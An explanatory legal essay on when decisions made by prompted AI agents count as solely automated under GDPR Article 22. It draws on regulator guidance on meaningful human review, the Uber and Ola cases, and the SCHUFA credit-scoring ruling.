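# Who Decided When a Person Prompts an AI Agent: Automated Decisions and Responsibility in European Law

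## What the law means by an automated decision, and what it means to prompt an agent

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on the use of personal data, has since 2018 restricted the important decisions about people that a machine may make alone. It therefore matters whether a person or a machine made the decision. Lawyers have mostly asked this about an official or a bank clerk who looks at a computer's result and then acts on it. The question is different for AI agents, which are systems built on language models that can carry out a whole task once someone describes it.

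Suppose a letting manager has forty applications for a few flats. She tells an AI agent to refuse the applicants who are likely to fall behind on the rent. The agent reads the applications, looks up what it can, chooses twenty-six people and emails each a refusal. The manager never opens their files. Who refused them? The agent chose whom to refuse, and the manager could not name any of them, but it acted only because she told it to, and she wanted a result of this kind.

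### The rule and its three conditions

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people a right to be spared decisions "based solely on automated processing" if the outcome has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. Such processing includes profiling, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their reliability or economic situation. Predicting which tenants will miss their rent is a clear example.

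In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling on credit scoring by the German agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU read Article 22 of the GDPR as defining an automated decision by three conditions, all of which must hold. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly. In *Minding the machine*, a study of the rule's earlier version, Bygrave (2000) described deciding about a person as taking a stance towards them that is binding enough that whoever takes it will probably act on it. A computer's output can therefore be a decision even if a bank calls it "advice". No human needs to be operating the computer, and Bygrave gave two reasons for this. The logical steps of a program are close enough to human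 deliberation for the purposes of the rule, and the person responsible for programming the software is in any case a human decision-maker in the background.

A legal effect is one that changes somebody's rights or duties. Many everyday cases fall under the other half of the condition. A bank that refuses a loan usually takes away no right the applicant had, yet the GDPR's explanatory text gives the automatic refusal of online credit as an example, along with electronic recruiting without human intervention. A rejected job applicant's legal position is also unchanged, but Bygrave argued that this makes no difference, and gave the example of psychometric tests after which no candidate gets an offer.

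The loss of a platform account is less clear-cut. Under *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data-protection authority (AEPD), an effect is significant if it can seriously affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, if it is prolonged or permanent, or, at the extreme, if it leads to exclusion or discrimination. A trader who sells only through one marketplace and permanently loses the account would very probably qualify, and closing the account may also end a contract, which is a legal effect. Somebody locked out of a game for an afternoon probably would not qualify. The AEPD's example of a harmless case is an agent that selects events and sends summaries to employees based on interests they have declared, whereas refusing someone a home is much closer to refusing them a loan.

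The GDPR forbids automated decisions in principle, with a few exceptions. Where an exception applies, the affected person gets special rights, including the rights to have a human intervene and to contest the outcome.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule's history helps explain its wording. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traced it to a French scandal of the 1970s over SAFARI, a government plan to bring together the state's records on each citizen under a single identifier. The 1976 bill that followed would have banned fully automated decisions by courts and public administrations, and the French parliament extended the ban to private bodies.

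France's 1978 law set two levels of strictness. A court could not base a judgment about a person's conduct on any automatic processing that described that person's profile or personality. Governments and companies could not base a decision about a person's conduct *solely* on such processing. So the word "solely" has been in the rule from the start, and the drafters chose it with a stricter alternative available, since they applied one to courts.

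Their reasons had less to do with accuracy than one might expect, and the parliamentary report admitted that human decisions might be "fallible" too. According to Djeffal, its author worried that decisions would lose their "humane character" and that there would be a general "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer". He had read about "crime coefficients" in the United States, but in France the danger was still mostly in the future.

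The idea reached the rest of the EU through Article 15 of the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which every member state had to write into its own law. The European Commission gave two reasons for it while the text was in draft. In 1990 it warned that people would lose their influence over institutions that decided on the sole basis of their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so an official may rely on it too heavily and abdicate their own responsibilities. In the first case the person being judged has no chance to be heard, and in both cases nobody is accountable for the outcome.

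Article 15 was narrower than the present rule in that it covered only processing meant to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their work performance or creditworthiness. Bygrave gives the example of a bank that automatically refuses a customer cash because the account is empty, which fell outside the article. A refusal based on an automated analysis of the customer's payment history would have fallen inside. The GDPR's text dropped the evaluation requirement. Djeffal reports that commentators disagree about whether to read it into the GDPR anyway, but the disagreement does not affect the letting case, since predicting arrears is an evaluation of the person on any view.

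It was also unclear whether the right applied only if a person invoked it. Norway left it to each individual to object, while Belgium prohibited such decisions. The Court of Justice has settled this for the GDPR, holding that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle and applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

During the GDPR negotiations, the European Parliament wanted a rule that profiling with serious effects must not rest "solely or predominantly" on automated processing and must include a human assessment. The final compromise kept only "solely". A mostly automated decision can therefore escape Article 22, provided the human involvement is real. Bygrave had compared the older rule to a house of cards because the whole rule falls if any one condition fails, and "solely" is the condition that a controller can most easily avoid.

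The text may change again, though probably not on this point. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would have recast Article 22. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital-rights network EDRi, found that an early compromise among the member states seemed to have removed the change to the article's structure. A later draft from June, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the right in its explanatory text and clarified the exception for decisions necessary to a contract. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks between the institutions could begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own.

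### Who is who, and what an agent does

Under the GDPR, the controller is the person or organisation that determines the purposes and means of using personal data, and it is responsible for that use. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions. The affected person, whom the GDPR calls the "data subject", is the individual the decision is about. In the letting example, the controller is the letting agency. The manager works for the agency and ordinarily acts in its name. If an outside company supplies the agent as an online service and handles the applicants' data for the agency, that company is normally a processor. The affected persons are the twenty-six applicants who were emailed refusals.

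The agent itself has no role in this scheme. The AEPD treats it as a means that the controller has chosen, and suggests imagining the same work done by people. If an agent books an employee's business trip, the controller should ask what the position would be if an office assistant or a hired travel agency had made the booking with the same data. This comparison helps to work out who is controller and who is processor, but it is not a reliable guide to Article 22. If an assistant read forty applications and refused twenty-six of them, those would be twenty-six human decisions and the article would not apply. If an agent did the same work, it might.

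An AI agent starts with a goal, which a user supplies in a prompt, an instruction in ordinary language. The language model then breaks the goal into smaller tasks and puts them in order, such as reading each application, finding evidence of income, looking for signs of missed payments, sorting the applicants and writing to those who are refused. For each task, the agent can use tools such as a database, a website or an email account. The results feed into the next step and can change the plan. If its permissions allow, the agent finishes by sending a refusal itself rather than only recommending one.

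An agent usually also has a system prompt before the user types anything. This consists of standing instructions from the organisation or the supplier that apply to every task. They might require the agent to write politely, or never to contact an applicant's employer. The AEPD names three groups who shape what an agent does: the developers who design and tune it, the team that deploys and configures it, and the user who sets the specific goal. The prompter, the person whose prompt sets the agent to work on a decision, is a user in this sense. She need not be present when the agent starts, because a user or an organisation can also schedule events that start it automatically.

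All this is quite different from the technology that the courts have dealt with so far. SCHUFA's score estimates the probability that a person will, for instance, repay a loan. The agency computes it by grouping the person with others who have similar characteristics and assuming that they will behave as that group has behaved. The same data and model produce the same score, as long as somebody controls the model and its inputs. The score then goes to a bank, which still has to do something with it.

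The AEPD points out that a slightly different word in the model's output, or a delay in the reply from an outside service, can change an agent's whole plan, so identical inputs may lead to different sequences of actions. Mistakes can also accumulate. An agent that words a database query badly may get back half the records, treat them as complete and draw conclusions from them, so a tenant with ten years of punctual payments could look like one with no history. The AEPD attributes this to loose implementation rather than to the nature of agents, and an organisation can do a lot to reduce it by fixing in advance the sources, the software versions and the order of the steps. But an agent constrained that much begins to resemble a scoring model, and much of the appeal of agents is that nobody has to specify the steps.

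Two of these differences matter most to the applicant. First, the agent carries out the refusal itself, so the process doesn't naturally pause for a person to look at a score. Second, the standard the agent applies comes partly from a sentence the manager typed that morning, whereas a credit score comes from a formula the agency built long before and uses for everyone.

### A person who comes before the machine

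The European rule was written for cases in which a computer first produces a result and a person then does or does not think about it. In 1992 the Commission warned about an official who gives the result too much weight. It explained in the same document that data processing might aid a decision but that "human judgement must have its place", and proposed that a lender who receives a bad score should make a "flesh and blood" study of the case before giving a final answer. Article 22 likewise guarantees affected people human intervention, which they request after the machine has produced its result. It is clear in all these cases where the human review should occur, even if it is hard to judge whether a given review is good enough.

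The letting manager is at the other end of the process. Lawyers considered people in that position early on, namely programmers, but gave them little weight. Bygrave raised the argument that no decision is ever *solely* automated, because human beings wrote the program, but rejected it because it would leave the rule with nothing to apply to. He concluded that "solely" had to be a relative notion, met when no person actively exercises any real influence on the outcome of the particular decision-making process. His example was a decision that bears a person's name but comes from a computer whose result nobody has actively assessed.

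The general test and the example lead to the same conclusion for a programmer or a reviewer, but they can lead to different conclusions for a prompter. The manager had real influence, because the agent would have turned away a different set of people if she had written "refuse anyone without a reference". But she did not assess any of the results. She may have done enough to make the refusals partly human under the general test, but nothing she did counts under the example.

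Both readings cause problems. If any prompt counts as human involvement, a controller can avoid Article 22 by having an employee type one line in the morning, and the rule has as little effect as it would under the argument about programmers. If no prompt counts, a manager who specifies exactly whom to refuse is in the same legal position as one who types "deal with these", although the first has left the agent almost nothing to decide.

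Bygrave anticipated a little of this in a footnote, where he allowed that "intelligent agents" might one day act and learn so independently that it would be hard to connect their behaviour with any particular human. Even then, he thought, the law could probably link the decisions to people. He was likely right, and in the letting case the link is easy to find, because the agency is the controller and the manager gave the order. But Bygrave was willing to call the programmer the decision-maker without accepting that the programmer's work stopped a decision from being solely automated. In the same sense, the refusals could be the manager's, hers to answer for within the agency, and still be automated decisions.

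## When human review counts and when it is a rubber stamp

The letting agency could try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. The agent would draft the twenty-six refusal emails and queue them for an assistant, who would look at each one and press send. The refusals are no longer solely automated if she really considers the applicants. But if she sends all twenty-six in two minutes, the applicants are no better off, and European regulators would still treat the refusals as automated decisions.

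### What regulators ask of a reviewer

The standard reading of "solely" comes from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), usually cited as WP251. The Working Party, an advisory body of the national data-protection authorities, revised the text in February 2018, shortly before the GDPR took effect. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Spanish and Dutch authorities still build on them.

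The Working Party began with the literal definition of a decision based solely on automated processing, which is one in which no human takes part. That definition alone would make the rule very easy to evade, since a single click is a kind of taking part. So the Working Party added that a controller cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". It gave the example of someone who routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result, which makes the review a rubber stamp and leaves the decision automated.

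To count, a review must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. In the Working Party's example of a decision outside Article 22, a computer produces what is in effect a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account before deciding.

A reviewer may read twenty-six files closely and agree with the agent about every one. It would be odd to call that a rubber stamp, even though the outcome is the same as it would have been without her. The Working Party's other requirements point to a better reading of "actual influence", because a person can have the authority to change a decision, study the data properly, and still agree. On this reading, actual influence means that she would have stopped a refusal if the file had given her a reason to.

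The review also has to come early enough. The Working Party contrasted a person who decides on a loan using a computer-made profile with an algorithm that decides on the loan and delivers the answer before anyone has meaningfully assessed the case. The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under draft guidance from the UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a person must take part before the organisation applies the decision, while they can still change it. A complaints desk that reconsiders refusals afterwards does not meet this requirement, however thorough it is. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) classes that kind of review as a safeguard for people who have already received an automated decision.

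In the ICO's view, spot checks are not enough either. If the assistant reviews every tenth refusal, the other nine are still solely automated. It also makes no difference that a person designed the system or typed in the data.

The ICO recognises one way of deciding in advance. A business that chooses which payment cards to accept has made the decision itself, and the machine that rejects a card only applies it. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform whose software allows or blocks a lease based on a person's letting history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour. There the software makes the decision, because it has to evaluate the person. The letting manager did set a rule of sorts in her prompt, but applying "likely to fall behind on the rent" requires evaluating the applicant. On the ICO's reasoning, her agent is much closer to the lettings platform than to the card machine.

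### Five ways for a review to fail

The Working Party did not explain how to tell whether a reviewer has enough authority or competence. The AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* recommends looking at the reviewer's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence, and a review can fail on any of these.

Authority means the power to change the outcome. The AEPD gives the example of a prisoner who applies for parole and whose report includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk of reoffending. A prison officer only ensures that the judge's decision is carried out and can change neither the decision nor the prediction, so the officer's involvement does not count as human review.

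Formal authority to change a decision may not be enough to make human review count. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a manager who gets an automatic email alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees immediately that the system has linked the alert to the wrong employee, but has never been told how to correct this.

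Competence is the ability to judge both the decision and the system behind it. If a computer makes a medical diagnosis, the AEPD expects a health professional from the relevant specialty to review it, because others would not know enough to dispute it. A doctor from another field might have full authority to overrule the machine without knowing when to do so. The Dutch authority adds that reviewers need at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. It cites an Austrian ruling that a controller must train its staff not to adopt those results uncritically. If no one person understands both the subject and the algorithm, the Dutch draft suggests using a team.

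Capacity covers the practical means to do the job, and the AEPD lists several. The reviewer must have a chance to step in, which may not exist if a system turns a passenger away just before a flight leaves. They also need the right information, including facts the system did not take into account, and software that displays it in a usable form. Above all, they need time. The AEPD imagines someone who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages each every day. That is about 21 pages a minute over an eight-hour day, and the person may have other duties.

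A reviewer can have all of this and still not examine the decision, which the AEPD describes as a lack of diligence. It warns that reviewers and the people who supervise them may defer to the system as an authority and question its decisions very rarely or never. Psychologists call the wider tendency automation bias and have measured it in experiments. To counter it, the AEPD proposes reviewing the decision process continuously, in some cases with more than one person supervising.

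Independence means that reviewers are free from outside pressure. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage its staff from questioning it, limit how many decisions they can dispute, or make life harder for those who do. The Dutch authority describes a case from Poland, where public employment offices introduced an algorithm for profiling the unemployed. The staff handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned employees not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Employees feared punishment for mistakes and rarely went against the algorithm.

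The organisation causes most of these failures. The assistant in the letting agency cannot give herself more time or a better screen, and she probably cannot risk annoying her manager. The Dutch authority therefore warns controllers against leaving the reviewer solely responsible for the outcome.

The Dutch authority also explains what a human reviewer is supposed to add. An algorithm may flag an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud where a person would see a misplaced comma. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. It may also produce a wrong result from an empty address field when the person's address is legally protected, as a letting agent's software might for a tenant who has fled a violent partner. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the authority thinks the decision could still count as solely automated.

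Whether a review is meaningful also depends on how the task is designed. In the Dutch authority's view, a person who only checks a finished result contributes less than one who works on the case earlier, particularly if it is unclear how the algorithm reached that result, although a thorough analysis at the end can still be meaningful. A risk score shown in red may suggest guilt before the reviewer has read anything. The draft suggests having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer, and then comparing the two. The letting assistant, by contrast, starts with a refusal that has already been written.

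### The Uber and Ola judgments of 2023

Courts have had few chances to apply these ideas. In the best-known case, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 4 April 2023 in three linked disputes between drivers and the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. The drivers wanted the companies to hand over and explain the data behind decisions about them. The GDPR gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, so it mattered whether these decisions were automated.

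In the Ola case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary, drivers asked about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys. One Uber case was about average ratings and the systems that matched drivers with passengers and set prices in advance. The other was about drivers who had lost their accounts. Lomas (2023), in *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola*, reported that the court found largely for the drivers.

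The case of the closed accounts matters most here because Uber said that people had decided to close them. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes four drivers who each received a message that Uber had deactivated their account for fraudulent activities. Only one message described what the driver had allegedly done. Uber told all four that the decision was final and that they could not get their accounts back.

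Uber described a two-step process. First, software applied dozens of rules that could detect many kinds of fraud. Two members of Uber's operational risk team then dealt with the case. According to EU Law Analysis (2021), Uber argued at first instance in 2021 that this team decided to end a driver's access, and the lower court accepted that the human involvement was real.

The Court of Appeal held that the staff reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers assisted the drivers. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, also says in its summary that the court rejected Uber's "human in the loop" defence on the facts. The deactivations were therefore solely automated, even though two employees had handled each of them.

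Some of the circumstances help explain the finding. WageIndicator notes that there was no personal contact before the drivers lost their accounts, and the drivers complained that they had no chance to give their side. A reviewer who sees only the software's alert and never hears from the driver has few ways to discover that a suspicious detour was caused by a closed road. Uber could point to named roles and a second reviewer, but the court wanted to know what the reviewers had contributed in these drivers' cases.

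In October 2023, after the judgment, a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had not complied with the order to explain itself. The penalties were €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) entry.

### The fine of 2026 and the missing reviewer

A later case against Uber involved far more money. On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. In the Reuters report *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Sterling called it the second-largest GDPR fine so far.

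The Uber case began when 171 French drivers complained to a human-rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, which lodged a collective complaint with the French regulator, the CNIL, in 2020. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. The investigation covered incidents between 2018 and 2022.

Uber's software monitored how drivers behaved and what customers thought of them. It suspended a driver's account when it detected signs of possible fraud, such as the driver seeming to take unnecessary detours or to accept trips without meaning to complete them. Low ratings also led to suspension, and persistently low ratings to permanent removal. Drivers could earn nothing through Uber while their accounts were blocked. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated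 decision-making*, the Dutch authority found that Uber had violated the ban on fully automated decisions and the duty to tell drivers about them, and that it had since stopped both violations.

CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) attributes the main finding to a "complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, made the same point: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

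Uber called the fine disproportionate and has appealed. It said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and became permanent only after human review, and it denied ever automating a permanent deactivation, for low ratings or any other reason. It also said that its current policies include human review and a way to dispute suspensions, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. No court had made a final decision by October 2026. The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* (2026) noted in August that neither side had published the full decision, so outsiders could not check the evidence on the disputed permanent removals.

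Uber reportedly defends the temporary suspensions differently from the permanent removals, by arguing that the suspensions were brief. That argument concerns whether a suspension affected the driver significantly enough, which is another of Article 22's conditions, and does not show that a person was involved in the decision. Uber could therefore win the factual argument about permanent removals and still lose on suspensions, if the court agrees with the regulator that even a temporary loss of income is serious.

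The fine and the 2023 judgment don't conflict, because they concern different steps. The judgment was about drivers whom Uber had permanently removed on grounds of fraud, in cases its risk team had reviewed. By the CNIL's account, the fraud part of the fine is about temporary suspensions, which the software imposed without waiting for human review.

The two kinds of case also require different proof. A regulator can show that nobody reviewed a suspension by looking at how the system works and at its logs. To show that a review was a sham, it has to find out what the reviewers read, how long they had, and whether they could realistically have said no. But a dispute over whether anyone reviewed a decision can become a dispute over whether the review was a sham. If the appeal court accepts that employees looked at every permanent removal, it would presumably still have to ask whether they did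 more than the two members of the risk team did.

The letting agency at first sent refusals before anyone had seen them, which put it in the position the Dutch authority ascribed to Uber. Hiring the assistant moves it to the position of the 2023 case, which is better only if she actually reviews the refusals.

### Employers who thought they were deciding

Uber knew that its software was blocking accounts, but many employers seem to have been making automated decisions without realising it. In March 2026 the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* reported that many employers who use automated recruitment tools are "likely relying on solely automated decisions". According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026), most of the employers thought their tools were only supporting decisions made by people.

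Suppose software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter carefully reads only the top thirty applications. She chose the person who got the job, but nobody chose to reject the other 470 applicants, and they are the ones with a complaint. The ICO told employers with meaningful human involvement to apply it consistently to all candidates within a hiring stage, which this recruiter does not do.

The ICO's evidence is limited because it came from over 30 employers who volunteered to talk between March 2025 and January 2026, in what the ICO describes as engagement rather than an audit or investigation. The ICO therefore qualifies its finding with "likely", and its report doesn't show what proportion of British employers are in this position. Volunteers may well be more careful than average, in which case the problem would be worse among employers generally. A separate ICO (2026) impact assessment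 from May also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

A commentary published by Chambers and Partners describes two options for an employer in this position. The employer can accept that it is making automated decisions and provide the safeguards the law requires, or it can change the process so that a person plays a genuine part in each candidate's case. But reading all 500 applications would remove much of the reason for buying the software.

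### The case for a number, and the case against

None of these authorities gives a numerical threshold for meaningful review, such as how many minutes a reviewer must spend on each case or what share of the machine's results reviewers must overturn. The Dutch draft states that there is "no ideal time unit", because it depends on the context. The AEPD's 21 pages a minute is plainly too fast, but that doesn't mean two pages a minute would be slow enough.

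This is a fair complaint. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, a maximum that Rijo put at roughly €1.78 billion for Uber. One Amsterdam court accepted Uber's risk team as human review, and a higher one rejected it. Since judges disagreed about the same two reviewers, a letting agency has little chance of predicting how a court would rule. Applicants who suspect a rubber stamp also have no figure to hold the agency to.

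Respondents to the Dutch consultation had similar worries. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of their replies, *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), records requests for more legal interpretation, practical examples and clear definitions of the terms in Article 22. Several respondents also asked what legal status the guidance would have. The authority published its final guidance that July, but its announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), left the meanings of "decision" and "significantly affected" for later work.

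The usual answer to the complaint is that organisations would game any fixed number. If the law required ninety seconds per case, the agency's software could disable the "send" button for ninety seconds, whether or not the assistant read the case. If the law required reviewers to overturn 5% of results, she could reverse every twentieth refusal without reading any of them. A conscientious assistant working with a very accurate agent might find mistakes in only 2% of cases, and her reviews would fail the test.

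The overturn rate is hard to interpret even when nobody is cheating. A low rate could mean a good system or an idle reviewer. A high rate might mean a bad system, which is how the ICO interprets it when reviewers regularly change decisions that people have challenged. It might also reflect what the Dutch authority calls algorithmic aversion, where people distrust an algorithm even though it is more accurate than they are.

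This answer works well against a threshold that would guarantee safety, but less well against one that would only raise suspicion. A regulator could presume that nobody reads a tenancy application in five seconds and leave the agency to prove otherwise. Making the assistant wait six seconds would help the agency very little, because passing the minimum would not count in its favour. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens already treats the overturn rate somewhat like this, as a starting point for further investigation.

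The same draft suggests a check that is harder to pass without reading the files. The controller plants misleading data or wrong results in the queue and sees whether reviewers notice. An assistant who blindly reverses every twentieth refusal would catch about one in twenty of the planted mistakes, while one who reads each application should catch most of the obvious ones. The agency chooses the mistakes, though, and could choose easy ones. The Dutch authority also warns that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm openly, a reluctance also seen in the Polish employment offices.

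## The credit-scoring ruling: when a score is already the decision

The letting agency runs its own software and employs its own reviewer, but in consumer credit one company usually produces the score and another acts on it. Each can say that the other made the decision, because the credit agency only supplied a number or because the bank only followed expert advice. On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on this arrangement in Case C-634/21, its first judgment on the meaning of Article 22.

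### A loan refused in 2018

In July 2018 a woman identified in court papers as OQ applied to the German bank TeamBank for a €5,000 EasyCredit loan. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96% and the bank turned her down. The score implies that about one in seven borrowers like her would fail to repay, and it fell into a class described as "significantly increased to high risk". SCHUFA had no record of her ever missing a payment.

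OQ asked SCHUFA what it knew about her and told it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only sent information to its customers, who made the decisions about contracts. The data-protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, and she appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden.

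The Wiesbaden judges doubted SCHUFA's account of who decided, because the score normally determined whether a lender would offer a contract and on what terms. In October 2021 they asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is already an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice adopted that phrase from their question in its answer, though it does not appear in the GDPR.

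### Three conditions, applied to the score

The ruling matters mostly because the Court applied Article 22's three conditions to SCHUFA's score rather than to the bank's refusal.

In paragraphs 44 to 46, the Court explained why it read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness as a probability. It relied partly on the GDPR's explanatory text, under which a decision "may include a measure".

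The Court dealt with the second condition, solely automated processing, in one paragraph (paragraph 47). Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, and the Wiesbaden court's question already described it as automated. The Court did not ask whether anyone at the bank had looked at OQ's application. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision to refuse her, but the judgment never mentions one. An employee's involvement in that decision would not have changed the Court's answer on this condition, because nobody at the bank took part in calculating the score.

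The third condition, a serious enough effect on the person, was harder because a score has no effect on anyone until someone uses it. The Court therefore looked at how lenders used the score in paragraphs 48 and 49. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court held that such a score, at the very least, affects the applicant significantly. It added in paragraph 50 that the score plays a "determining role" in the granting of credit.

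A week later, Nathan Genicot found this order curious in his Verfassungsblog commentary *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). He thought the Court had swapped the first and third conditions, since it considered whether the score determined the applicant's outcome only under the condition on effects. The order matters for human review because a bank employee who really weighs each application reduces the score's effect without making the score any less automated. If she reduces that effect enough, the score stops being a decision.

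### The gap between the agency and the bank

The Court's other argument, in paragraphs 61 to 63, was that OQ might be unable to find out how her score was produced. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of an automated decision, because it would not have made one. The bank might owe her an explanation, but a bank generally does not know how the agency arrived at the score. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and saw a risk that companies would get round Article 22 by dividing the work between them. A later case, C-203/22, dealt with what an adequate explanation has to contain.

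The Court held in paragraph 73 that "the automated establishment, by a credit information agency, of a probability value" about a person's ability to meet future payment commitments is automated individual decision-making under Article 22(1) if a third party "draws strongly" on that value to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person. Such scoring is then unlawful unless an exception in Article 22(2) applies.

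A score can be an automated decision even if a loan officer signs the refusal letter, and her signature does not correct any flaws in the score. Companies can no longer safely assume that Article 22 does not apply as long as a person takes the last step, as they generally did before the ruling, according to Noguera.

### How strong is "strongly"?

The Court answered the question as the Wiesbaden court had put it and did not itself examine how banks use SCHUFA's scores. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* stresses that the Court did not presume in general that the score determines what banks do. National courts have to establish case by case whether it does, so the ruling does not make every SCHUFA score an automated decision.

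The SCHUFA ruling gives no measure of how heavily a lender relies on a credit score. "Draws strongly", "determining role" and "in almost all cases" are three different descriptions, and the last can mislead because a lender may have other reasons for refusing people with poor scores. For example, a bank might refuse ninety-five of a hundred applicants with poor scores. If those ninety-five also earn too little to repay the loan, the bank would have refused them without SCHUFA's score, and the refusal rate shows only that two assessments agreed.

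A better test is whether the bank refuses applicants who have a poor score but an otherwise good case. PayTechLaw reports that the Wiesbaden court observed that an insufficient score almost always led to a refusal, even where the loan otherwise appeared worthwhile. If so, the score was overriding the other reasons, which is much better evidence that the bank drew strongly on it than a high refusal rate is. The Court of Justice kept the refusal rate but left out the observation that the loans otherwise appeared worthwhile.

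The Wiesbaden finding also doesn't link higher scores to approval, only low scores to rejection. A bank may reject everyone below a certain score and then reject half of the remaining applicants because of their income. The score did not determine the outcome for those remaining applicants, although SCHUFA calculated it in the same way.

Genicot raises a related difficulty for the agency. The same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as the only criterion, but not when another bank treats it as one element among several. A controller has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, and at that point the agency cannot know how its customers, who also include employers and insurers, will use the score.

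This is a serious objection, since a company should be able to tell whether its own conduct is lawful. But it understates how much SCHUFA knows about its customers. SCHUFA sells scores under contract and could ask buyers how they use them, or forbid them to refuse people on the score alone. It also supplied TeamBank with a scorecard made for EasyCredit, so it must have a fair idea of what that scorecard is for. The objection is stronger for a general-purpose score that thousands of businesses buy.

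Genicot suggests treating a credit agency's scores as decisions in every case. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose scores and the key factors that lowered them for a reasonable fee, whatever anyone later does with the scores. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, the vzbv, similarly asked for a law stating that credit scores are in principle decisive for the companies that use them. Under either rule, an agency would know from the start whether Article 22 covers its scores. The drawback is that Article 22 would then cover scores that a bank saw but ignored. Genicot still welcomed the ruling because it gave Article 22 an effective scope.

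Under the ruling, one loan application could also involve two automated decisions. In paragraph 63 the Court accepted that the bank's refusal might fall under Article 22 as well. If TeamBank's software had rejected every applicant below a threshold, OQ could have had a claim against SCHUFA for the score and another against TeamBank for the refusal. PayTechLaw notes that claimants had so far sued only SCHUFA, but warns banks that using a score as a knock-out criterion could trigger Article 22. It advises banks that want to avoid this to document how much weight they gave the score and what else they considered.

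### What courts have accepted as proof

An applicant cannot see how a bank reached its decision, so much depends on who has to prove that the score determined it. German courts disagreed about this for two years. In May 2024 the regional court in Leipzig held that an abstract risk of determining influence was enough, and prohibited SCHUFA from calculating and passing on the claimant's score automatically. In April 2025 the court in Bayreuth presumed such influence because SCHUFA is central to the credit market and businesses pay for its scores. It found that SCHUFA had not rebutted the presumption and awarded the claimant €3,000. A month earlier, a court in Bamberg had awarded €1,000, relying on similar reasoning and on letters from banks. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal against all three judgments.

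The higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg ruled differently, in decisions that PayTechLaw also describes. They required concrete evidence that the score had determined a particular refusal, and dismissed claims that lacked it. They did not presume that lenders had relied on the score, because German consumer-credit law requires lenders to consider other factors, such as income and assets.

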